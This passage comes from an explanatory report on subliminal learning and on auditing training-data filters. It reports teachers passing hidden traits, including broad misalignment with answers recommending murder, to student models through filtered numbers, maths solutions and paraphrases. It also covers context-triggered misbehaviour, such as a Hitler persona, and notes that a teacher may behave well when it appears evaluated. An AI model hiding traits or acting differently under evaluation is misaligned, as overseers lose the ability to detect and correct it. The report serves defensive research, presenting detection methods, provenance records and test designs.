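GPT-4.1 nano named the owl 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers tried ten animals and trees, and every student moved towards its teacher's favourite. Students showed no such shift when their teacher had no favourite or a different one, so training on numbers alone does not cause it. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so their order matters.

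Students also acquired the preference when trained on short Python programs. The researchers had first removed every program that contained the animal's name, then those in which GPT-4.1 found subtler references, which were fewer than 1%.

### Misalignment passed on through correct reasoning

Cloud and colleagues also tested a more worrying trait, broad misalignment. Their teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. It generated number sequences, and the researchers removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers to eight neutral questions almost 10% of the time. The rate was 0% for the original GPT-4.1 and below 1% for students whose teachers had trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes.

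The experiment closest to real instruction data used worked solutions to school maths problems. A filter removed every solution that had a wrong final answer or that a GPT-4.1 judge scored below 78 out of 100 for alignment. Students of the misaligned teacher still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder. The rate for the other students was again below 1%.

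The filter rejected 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions, compared with 23% for the teacher trained on secure code and 12% for the one trained on the teaching examples. Some of that difference may come from wrong answers rather than signs of misalignment. Still, a developer who compared these rates before training a student would have had a reason to look more closely at the misaligned teacher, even though its remaining solutions looked clean.

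### Why training reveals what reading does not

Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed some hints of the trait, which would be the simplest explanation for its transfer. They found none when they searched the data by hand, and a language model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. When they put the examples into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training on them, its preferences did not change, even with the entire dataset in the prompt.

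They propose that the effect comes from shared weights. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and that giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount εd, where d is the direction of the change. The teacher's outputs on any input then change by about εJd, where J is the matrix that shows how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one training step to match these outputs, using squared error, its weights move in the direction s = Jᵀ(εJd). The overlap between the two changes is:

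s · d = ε‖Jd‖²

Leaving out the factor ε, the overlap between the student's movement and d is the squared length of Jd, so it can't be negative. For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output, with d = (1, 2) and J = (3, 1). Then Jd = 5, the student moves in the direction (15, 5), and the overlap is 15 + 10 = 25. This result holds for any input, so the input can be a list of numbers even if d came from training on owls.

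The proof covers a single small training step on the teacher's full outputs. In the experiments, students were trained for many steps on sampled and filtered text, so the proof does not guarantee those results. It also gives only the direction of the change, and the change could be too small to notice. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, most of the difference between their outputs is unrelated to the trait, and the argument no longer applies.

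Later work helps explain why only some traits transfer. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that traits which a steering vector could not induce, such as a preference for rabbits or giraffes, also failed to pass to students. Across traits, success at steering and success at transfer had a correlation of 0.75. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student made transfer 2.7 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.8 times as strong in a Llama model. Because the noise has no meaning, this result supports the view that the signal depends on accidental features of a particular set of weights.

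### Faithful paraphrases

Number sequences are unlike most instruction data. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, used ordinary sentences, in the closest test so far of a filter for coherence:

1. They collected 1,000 sentences with no connection to animals, such as a description of how microscopes magnify small objects.
2. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase each sentence 15 or 16 times without changing the meaning.
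3. A model judge scored the fidelity of each paraphrase from 0 to 1. The researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less, and those that contained words associated with the animal.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.
5. They compared this student with one trained on paraphrases by a teacher that had no favourite animal.

A second judge rescored the paraphrases for the animals with the strongest effects and rejected only about 2% of those the first judge had accepted.

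The researchers then repeated the experiment with sentences that attacked the teacher's favourite, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures". The table shows how much more often students named the animal than the comparison student did, in percentage points:

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
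| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tested |

A stricter threshold would probably not have helped, because the judge scores meaning and these paraphrases kept the meaning of the originals. The signal seems to lie in the choice between equally good wordings, which a coherence filter is not designed to penalise.

Only two of the five preferences transferred strongly, and the researchers used those two for the hostile sentences. That second result is also less striking because the hostile content had no measurable effect of its own. When a teacher with no favourite paraphrased the hostile sentences about dolphins, its student named the dolphin 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before any training. The hidden signal therefore had no opposing effect to overcome, and text that does change a student's opinions might cancel it.

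No one systematically checked by hand whether the paraphrases were faithful, so the teachers may have left slight differences in tone. The researchers did read the hostile paraphrases that the second judge flagged, and found seven about dolphins that softened or reversed the criticism. These made up 0.3% of those accepted, which is probably too few to explain an 18-point change.

### A judge that gives only scores

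A trait can reach the student even if the model that has it writes none of the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and a judge scores them. A program converts each score into its distance from the group's average, and training makes the above-average answers more likely.

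The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote only lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model with a preference for one animal, and it scored each list by the log-probability it gave the text. For each run, the researchers trained a second student from the same weights with a judge that preferred a different animal, then compared the two students.

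The researchers tested 48 combinations of student, type of list, pair of animals and way of giving the judge its preference. Two failed a check that the lists were valid. In 17 of the others, the student's preference moved towards the judge's, at a 5% false-discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the positive results). The remaining 29 did not meet that standard, which does not rule out an effect.

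The scores carried the preference through crude features of the text. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, and they favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal in the prompt. In two combinations, the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed. The students changed as much as before overall, but the preference no longer transferred, which is good evidence that the removed part had caused the transfer.

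The effects were small. Where the researchers established transfer, the ratio of the probabilities of the two animals' names differed by about 7% on average between the paired students. They sampled actual answers in 12 combinations and saw a change in two, which chance could produce across that many tests.

Kim and Choi also made judges prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers, while the students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Transfer appeared at some point during training in seven of 12 combinations, and it reached the students' answers in four. At the end of training it was present in six, but in two of those the student had moved away from the judge's preference. A developer therefore cannot assume that a student will copy its judge.

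When the judge came from the other model family, the researchers detected no transfer in any of the 46 valid combinations. They also detected none with larger judges, even from the student's own family. The larger judges' preferences still affected their scores, but they favoured different texts, which did not move the student's preference in the same way.

### What this means for judges that filter data

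A judge that filters a dataset scores each example once, before training, whereas the judge in this experiment scored new output from the student at each of 80 steps. A filtering judge also usually works from a written rubric, and a threshold then discards most of the information in its scores. If the threshold is 4.5, examples that score 4.6 and 4.9 are equally likely to enter the dataset. The reinforcement learning results therefore don't show that an ordinary quality filter passes on its judge's traits.

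Selection can carry a trait when the score isolates that trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests a method for selecting preference data. For each prompt x, the method measures how much a system prompt s strengthens a model's preference for the chosen response y⁺ over the rejected one, y⁻:

w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

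Suppose s is "You are extremely sycophantic". If the first bracket is 3 and the second is 1, w is 2, and the pair is a good candidate for making a student sycophantic. Students trained on pairs selected this way showed more of the chosen trait than students trained on random pairs. The effect also transferred to student models other than the scoring model.

Unlike a normal judge's score, this score subtracts whatever the model would prefer without the prompt. In Kim and Choi's experiment, the trait accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect on the student. A quality filter would probably pass on much less of a trait than a filter built to select for it, but neither experiment measured how much. Choosing a judge from a different family than the student is an easy precaution, and a developer may already want an unrelated judge to avoid ordinary biases.

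### Reasons to doubt its practical importance

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank sets its size. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

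The effect also depended on the system prompt. One set of students was trained with Qwen's default system prompt on data from a wolf-loving teacher. These students mentioned wolves in 50% of their answers when tested with the same prompt and in 13% without it, not far above the original model's 9%. Disabling the LoRA addition at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect.

These results are limited to small open models and simple preferences. The strongest evidence for subliminal learning comes from experiments using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models, so outsiders cannot check whether the same explanation applies. Commercial fine-tuning services often use LoRA, and many assistants have the same system prompt in training and in use.

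A behavioural test may also miss a trait that a student still has. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, removed the default system prompt from students that had acquired a preference for owls, and the students stopped mentioning owls. But on every test prompt, their activations still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with owls. Adding a student's change in activations to the original model made that model mention owls, even without the system prompt.

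Most of these experiments also use an unrealistic setup, in which one teacher with an exaggerated trait generates every training example. A real dataset often mixes text from several models with human writing, which should dilute the signal.

Students may also acquire a teacher's topic without its attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and others on numbers from a teacher that hated them. Asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named cats 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teacher 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. However, students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson rarely named those as their favourites.

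### Transfer between model families

Experiments with number sequences suggest that traits mostly do not transfer between model families. Cloud and colleagues tested every pairing of four OpenAI models, and only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights, passed preferences to each other. They found no reliable transfer in either direction between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* likewise reports that a steering vector from one model predicted that model's own output better than it predicted another model's.

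Natural language may differ from other kinds of data by carrying traits between different base models. Gisler and colleagues cite an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which answers to Alpaca questions carried traits between such models, although the filtered text still contained some associations with the trait. Vo and colleagues cite a similar finding by Aden-Ali and colleagues. The selected preference data that made students sycophantic also had this effect across models.

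Both sets of results can be right. Readers should not be able to see a signal that depends on one model's weights, and it should have no effect on other models. A signal that works on several models probably relies on associations they share, which a filter could look for. This is only a plausible interpretation, because no experiment has compared the two kinds of signal directly.

Models from different developers may also become similar through training. In an experiment with small image classifiers, Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer stopped when teacher and student had different starting weights. Part of it returned when they first trained the student to imitate the teacher's original outputs. Developers often train one model on another's output, so having different developers is weak evidence that two models are unrelated.

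### Testing the teacher and recording who wrote what

A trait that can't be detected in the text may still show in the teacher's behaviour. Gisler and colleagues suggest evaluating the teacher directly for unwanted traits. A developer can test the teacher for sycophancy, deception and compliance with harmful requests before generating any data. Such tests would easily have identified the owl-loving teachers and the misaligned copy of GPT-4.1.

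The main limit is that a developer can only test for traits someone has thought of. Cloud and colleagues also warn that a teacher may behave well when it appears to be under evaluation. Testing the student for the teacher's known trait is not a complete substitute, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a teacher's trait can strengthen different but related traits in the student.

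Provenance records make these tests more useful. For each example, a developer can record which model wrote it, which model judged it, the exact version and base model of each, and the system prompt. If a teacher later turns out to be misaligned, the developer can find and remove every example it wrote. The records also show whether the teacher and student share a base model, the case where the risk is greatest.

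Vo and colleagues found that a trait can persist through ten generations of students, which supports checking a model's earlier teachers as well as its most recent one. They fine-tuned a model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on number sequences from the owl-preferring model, trained another copy on that student's sequences, and continued for ten generations. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer. Averaged over three chains, students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. A developer who checked only the most recent teacher's training data would have found only numbers. The researchers chose two of the three starting teachers because much of their output passed the format filter, so the trait may fade faster in other chains.

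Nobody has yet shown in a controlled comparison that keeping records makes student models safer. The argument for records is that they take little effort to keep and that the other remedies depend on them. They would also help if someone planted a trait deliberately.

Using a teacher from another model family is better supported by direct evidence, at least for signals in numbers, but it can mean giving up the best available teacher if that teacher belongs to the student's family. It is also impossible when a model learns from its own output, as GPT-3 did in *Self-Instruct*.

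### Finding an unknown trait in the weights

Some defences work only if the developer already knows the trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tried to remove that requirement with a method called STIFLE (*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, 2026). They assume that a teacher's trait affects everything the teacher writes in much the same way, while the skills a student learns vary from task to task.

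1. The teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, such as coding, maths and summaries.
2. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records the change in its weights, Δⱼ.
3. A program computes the average change Δ̄ and a matrix S, which describes how the changes vary around that average.
4. It estimates the direction of the trait as û = S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1.

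Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces directions that vary a lot between datasets. Suppose there are three datasets and only two directions, at right angles to each other:

| Direction | Change in each dataset | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1 | 0.0067 | 150 |
| Coding skill | 8, 2, 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The two rows are uncorrelated in this example, so S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance. The average change points mostly towards coding skill, but after this division the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

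A developer can then change how much of û a fine-tuned model contains:

θ(α) = θ_base + Δ − α(Δ · û)û

With α = 1, this removes the whole component along û. Much larger values push the model far in the opposite direction, which can make the trait easier to see.

Egan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with animal preferences and ten tasks. They used nine tasks to estimate the direction and the tenth to test it. On every task they measured, some value of α up to 1 removed the preference without harming the student's performance. At values of roughly 5 to 8, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A developer who didn't know the trait could therefore identify it by reading the answers.

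STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait. A teacher's general writing style may be as consistent across tasks as a hidden trait, so someone still has to interpret the result. The experiments covered one model, rank-8 LoRA and animal preferences from a system prompt. The researchers have not tested a trait that appears only in certain contexts, which would break the assumption of consistency. STIFLE also requires a separate training run for each dataset, with the student's own base model.

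Two other methods need fewer runs. Amjith and colleagues examine one student at a time with a "weight lens". For each of 12,688 English words, it measures how strongly the change in the student's weights points towards the model's internal representation of that word. The hidden trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. The method also distinguished almost perfectly between these students and students with no trait.

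SALVE, the method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searches for a prompt that would account for the training data. On preference data selected with the instruction "You are an evil, misaligned AI", it recovered prompts that described the same trait. This is encouraging because asking a model to read the data and name the trait had failed in the original experiments.

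The weight lens has worked so far on animals, colours, patterns and art styles, which all have obvious names. It may be harder to apply to a habit that no single word describes, such as giving deliberately weak help with safety research.

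## Testing a filter by auditing what it keeps and training on it

Developers can test a filter by having people label some of the examples it kept and discarded, which shows how often it was wrong. They can also train models on the filtered data to see whether filtering affected their performance. Developers need both tests because removing bad examples does not always improve a model trained on the rest, and some harmful examples look fine to a reader. In published comparisons, quality filters often do little better than random choice on large, varied datasets. They help more when the data is noisy, the budget is small or the goal is narrow.

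### How many examples to label

Suppose people label n randomly chosen examples and find that a share p of them are sound. The 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In the *Self-Instruct* audit, 54% of 200 examples were sound, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200) = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, or 800. The size of the full dataset hardly matters, so 800 labels are about as informative for a million examples as for 50,000.

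This formula fails for rare faults. If people find no unsafe examples in the sample, it gives a margin of zero, even though the rest of the data may contain some. A better approach is to work out how common unsafe examples could be without any appearing in the sample. If a share q of the data is unsafe, a sample of n examples contains none with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 is therefore still compatible with a rate of about 1%, or 1,000 unsafe examples in a dataset of 100,000.

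This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of labelled examples. To lower it to 0.1%, people would have to label about 3,000 examples and find none unsafe. This holds only if they recognise every unsafe example. If they miss half, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with an unsafe rate of about 2%.

A simple random sample also contains few examples of rare kinds. If refusals make up 4% of a dataset, a sample of 300 will include only about 12. A developer who cares about refusals should draw a separate sample of them.

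### Auditing the discarded examples

Labels for the kept examples show how many faults remain, but not how much good data the filter removed. Suppose a filter keeps 80,000 examples and discards 20,000, and people label 300 from each group:

| Group | Faulty in the sample | Estimated faulty | Estimated sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, 80,000 | 15 of 300 (5%) | 4,000 | 76,000 |
| Discarded, 20,000 | 120 of 300 (40%) | 8,000 | 12,000 |

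By this estimate, the filter caught 8,000 of 12,000 faulty examples, a recall of 67%, and discarded 12,000 of 88,000 sound ones, about 14%. The developer has to scale up each sample separately, because pooling the labels ignores how much larger the kept group is and would give a recall of 120 / 135, or 89%. The labellers should not know which group an example came from, since they may look harder for faults in examples they know the filter rejected.

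People can't read a million examples, so some researchers use models to audit whole datasets. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to label Tulu 3 and SmolTalk, a public instruction dataset with about 1.1 million examples. In both datasets, the model rated more than 80% of the instructions good or excellent and about 10% poor or very poor, usually because they were unclear or lacked context. Llama Guard 2 rated 97% of Tulu 3 and 99% of SmolTalk safe.

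The remaining 3% of Tulu 3 is about 28,000 examples. Some of them may come from its safety training data, which includes harmful requests on purpose. All these figures come from model judgments, so a developer would still need human labels for a sample before treating the figures as error rates.

Labelling everything revealed that unclear instructions tended to get worse responses in single exchanges. In longer conversations, the responses were often good even when the first request was unclear, because later messages clarified it. A filter that reads only the first exchange could discard many of these conversations by mistake.

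### A training comparison with four arms

To find out whether the faults matter, a developer can train copies of the same model on four versions of the data, known as the arms of the comparison:

| Arm | What it means if the stronger filter does better |
|---|---|
| All the data | Filtering helped, for whatever reason |
| Random removal of the same number of examples | The improvement did not come just from training on less data |
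| A surface filter that removes the same number | A cheap rule, such as one based on length, would not have done as well |
| The stronger filter | |

Comparing a filter with random removal is especially important in safety experiments, because ordinary fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals, and training on less of it may do less damage whichever examples are removed. For the largest model trained on SafeTulu, random removal alone accounted for nearly half of the improvement.

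The developer should also test the model before any fine-tuning, as a baseline. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* that studies of data selection often omit this baseline. In some of their experiments, even the best selection methods failed to improve on the original model.

Training length can confound the comparison with the full dataset. If every model goes through its data three times, the one trained on all the data takes more steps than the others. A second run on the full data, stopped after as many steps as the filtered runs took, would show whether this matters.

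Another control separates the effect of the data from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones written by the starting model. The model trained on its own answers was much less harmful than the one trained on the original answers. This suggests that most of the damage came from what was new in the data, which a filter can change.

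### Seeds, random draws and training settings

One training run per arm is not enough, because chance affects the results. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on Dolly five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which controls the random choices in training. The spread was widest after four passes through the data, when the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Some of this spread came from randomness in how the models generated their answers.

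Suppose results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With one run per arm, the difference between two arms has a margin of error of about 8 points (1.96 × 3 × √2). With five runs per arm, it is about 4 points (1.96 × 3 × √(2/5)). Many reported differences between filters are smaller than that.

Comparing a filter with random removal requires several random draws as well as several training seeds. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) drew five random sets of 10,000 examples from a pool of more than a million and trained Qwen2-7B on each. The average scores ranged from 57.0 to 59.3. A filter that scored 58.5 would have scored higher than four of these draws and lower than the fifth.

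How a filter compares with random selection also depends on how the random examples are drawn. In an experiment by Ivison and colleagues with 326,000 examples, random selection scored three points lower when every example was equally likely to be chosen than when the sources were balanced. Selection with the embedding model NV-Embed-v2 scored between the two, so it beat the first random baseline but not the second. To test whether a filter picks the right examples within each source, a developer can compare it with randomly removing the same number of examples from each source as the filter did.

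Training settings can reverse a result. In *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) compared LIMA, a hand-curated set of 1,000 examples, with Alpaca-Longest, the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They trained Llama 2 7B on each set under 16 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of passes through the data.

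Moon and colleagues list five combinations of settings under which Alpaca-Longest was better and two under which LIMA was better. A researcher who chose one combination arbitrarily could have reported either result. They recommend tuning the settings for each dataset and comparing the best results. Most earlier studies they surveyed trained this model for only three passes over 1,000 examples, but 15 passes worked much better. Some published rankings may therefore compare models that had not been trained for long enough.

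### Separate measures of capability, attack success and over-refusal

A student that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% but is useless, so a developer also needs a test of over-refusal, such as XSTest, and a test of capability.

Capability tests also help interpret safety results. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single character. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, so models that had become less capable appeared less safe. They measured coherence by the perplexity of the answers under GPT-2, an older language model, and found that models whose answers had higher perplexity also got higher harmfulness scores. Reading a few dozen answers would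 reveal the same problem.

The choice of safety test can also change the conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks and used two evaluators: one checked whether the model had complied, and Llama Guard checked whether the answer was harmful. The two measures did not agree well. They can differ because a model may comply harmlessly, as one model that Fraser and colleagues trained did when asked for hate speech.

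A developer should choose the tests and evaluators before seeing any results. The evaluator should not be the guard model that filtered the data, because unsafe content that this model misses would stay in the training data and also go undetected in the student's answers.

### Do quality filters beat random choice?

Early evidence on model judges was mixed. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, the paper that introduced the Deita models, selected 6,000 examples from each of two pools and trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them. The cleaner pool came from the training data of leading open models of the time. The noisier one combined Alpaca, Dolly and two other datasets. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10:

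| Selection method | Cleaner pool | Noisier pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| ChatGPT scores, from 50,000 examples | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Trained scorer, from 50,000 examples | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Trained scorer, from the whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

When ChatGPT scored each response separately for accuracy, as in *AlpaGasus*, the examples it chose were worse for training than random ones. One problem was that it gave most examples similar scores. Liu and colleagues instead took 2,000 Alpaca examples and had ChatGPT improve each response five times in succession, then rank all six versions together, which made small differences easier to see. They trained a smaller model to predict the scores and used it as their own scorer.

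The trained scorer performed best, partly because it had more examples to choose from. When it chose from only 50,000, as ChatGPT did, it was no better than random selection on the cleaner pool. On the noisier pool, selecting the longest responses worked almost as well as applying the trained scorer to the full pool. Chance may also have affected the results. In the paper's diversity experiment, random selection scored 4.34 on the noisier pool instead of 4.93, though the setup may have been slightly different.

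Selecting examples by length also worked well in *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Alpaca-Longest, the 1,000 longest examples in the Alpaca dataset. Llama 2 7B did better when trained on these than when trained on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had scored highest. Most of the longest examples had a ChatGPT score of only 3.5, so *AlpaGasus*, which kept only examples scoring at least 4.5, would have discarded them.

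GPT-4 was the main judge of the trained models, and it may be biased toward long answers. But Alpaca-Longest also beat LIMA, by 46% to 28% with the rest ties, even though the two models' answers were about the same length. People told to ignore length preferred the Alpaca-Longest model to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons. The win over LIMA is less certain because it depends heavily on the training settings. On Evol-Instruct, a better dataset than Alpaca, selecting examples by length worked only slightly better than selecting them by ChatGPT's scores.

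Xia and colleagues tested selection on larger and more varied pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million examples, and 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. They used six methods that do not need a stronger outside model, including IFD, and trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B on 10,000 examples from each. No method consistently beat random selection by more than one point, the margin they counted as substantial.

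ZIP, a method that chooses examples with little text in common, came closest to reliably beating random selection. On WildChat, it beat the average random draw by 1.2 points with Llama 3 and 1.3 with Qwen2. On OpenHermes, it was 0.7 points ahead with Qwen2 and slightly behind with Llama 3. The researchers found no statistically significant improvement for any method, but they compared only one selection per method with five random draws, so they could easily have missed a gain of about a point. They left out judges such as ChatGPT because of the cost, so the results do not show how well a good judge would do at this scale.

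Xia and colleagues then grouped similar examples and used length to choose from each group. With Llama 3, this method beat every random draw on both pools. With Qwen2, it roughly matched the average random draw on OpenHermes and did slightly worse on WildChat. Length may be more useful for a weaker starting model.

More recent comparisons are also mixed. Nayak and colleagues found that random selection often matched or beat popular selection methods, especially when more examples were selected. The best method also changed with the pool. Selecting by gradients worked better than selecting by embeddings on most tasks when the pool was Tulu 2, but embeddings did as well or better with a newer pool. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which trains models to reason about images and text, reports that filtering by length or difficulty made results worse. Its developers attributed this to a loss of variety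 in the answers and kept all 583,000 examples.

### When filtering pays

Filtering helps more when the pool contains many bad examples. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the trained scorer beat random choice by 0.74 points on the noisier pool and 0.35 on the cleaner one. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a budget of 10,000 examples. On one of its noisier pools, training on the selected examples beat training on the full data by 4.9 points with Llama 3 8B and 3.3 with Qwen2.5-7B. The method also beat the best of its baselines, which included random choice, by roughly 1% to 3%.

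*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that, for several selection methods, models trained on the selected 10% of the data did better on nearly every test than models trained on all of it. Comparison with a model trained on a random 10% is also needed to show how much of the gain came from choosing the right examples.

Nayak and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why selection helps most with small budgets and narrow goals. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove an upper limit on how much the best selection can improve the student's loss compared with random choice. Leaving out two other terms, it has this form:

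advantage ≤ c₁B^(−1/d) + c₂W

B is the number of examples selected, d is the number of dimensions in the data's numerical representation, and W measures how different the pool is from the target task. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the model and the data. The first term shrinks as B grows, because a large random sample covers the pool well. The second term does not shrink, so selection can still help even when B is large if the target is a small part of a broad pool. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it does not guarantee that a particular filter will help.

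Experiments broadly support this. Nayak and colleagues found the largest gains with small budgets, starting from 500 examples. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) selected 8,192 examples and found only a small improvement over random selection when the pool and the target data came from the same source.

Strict filtering can remove too much variety from a general assistant's training data. Djuhera and colleagues took 100,000 examples each from Tulu 3 and SmolTalk and kept about 80,000 with the best instructions and responses. Requests for information fell to 12% of the mixture, from 25% in Tulu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk. Llama 3.1 8B trained on this mixture scored 48.8 on HumanEval, a coding test, compared with 50.6 for the Tulu 3 sample and 52.4 for the SmolTalk sample. Adding 3,000 slightly lower-rated examples from the depleted categories raised the score to 51.2.

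Applied to the full datasets, this approach produced TuluTalk, a mixture of 808,000 examples. Training on TuluTalk gave an average score of 51.6 over 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.4 for SmolTalk and 50.3 for Tulu 3, even though it is smaller than either. The main results do not include a random mixture of the two datasets, so the small gain may come from combining them rather than from the filter.

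Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, use a filter that sorts examples into seven types of task and fixes the share of each to protect variety. The filter uses different scorers for different types. For example, a maths solution gets the score of its weakest step, since one wrong step can ruin the answer.

A filter also has to improve the model more than using the same computation for extra training would. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+, their embedding method, was more efficient than training on more random examples only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. A better teacher may also help more than a filter. Guha and colleagues found no clear benefit from their answer filters, but they raised the average score from 35.9 to 39.1 by replacing DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B as the teacher for science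 questions.

Nearly all these comparisons measured capability, so a developer who filters for safety needs to run the same four arms with safety tests.

### Models that misbehave only on familiar prompts

Good results on all three measures can still be misleading. An imperfect filter leaves some flawed examples among many good ones, much like the mixtures that Dubiński and colleagues tested. Models trained on those mixtures misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled the flawed data.

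When insecure code made up 90% of its training data, GPT-4o still looked normal on the standard questions, but 25% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt told it to format them as a Python string. Training on good data afterwards reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations looked almost normal on the standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the formatting instruction.

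A developer can look for this behaviour by adding a matched-prompt test to every arm:

1. Group the training examples by subject and format. Include groups from which the filter removed many examples, since any that it missed are probably similar.
2. Take a cue from each group, such as a topic, a system prompt or an output format.
3. Write each test question in two versions, one plain and one with the cue. Dubiński and colleagues paired "How do I make a quick buck?" with a version about the maritime industry.
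4. Give both versions to the starting model and to a model trained on clean data of the same kind. If those models also misbehave, the cue itself may be the cause.
5. Repeat the test with several training seeds, and report each question separately.

In the experiment with insecure code for teaching, where prompts mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose, GPT-4.1 models trained on that code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code, the clean-data comparison, almost never did. Each group had seven models, so one unusual run cannot explain the difference.

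Separate results for each question are useful because an average can hide a serious failure. After training on the 10,000 good conversations, the remaining misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions. A small test can also miss rare misalignment. If 0.41% of answers are misaligned, a test with 300 answers has about a 29% chance of finding none (0.9959³⁰⁰).

The cues should include prompts that share words with the training data but have a different meaning. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography, with a system prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, most of the trained models almost never said they were Hitler, but many did when the prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character. A developer who tested only prompts with the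 original meaning would have missed this trigger.
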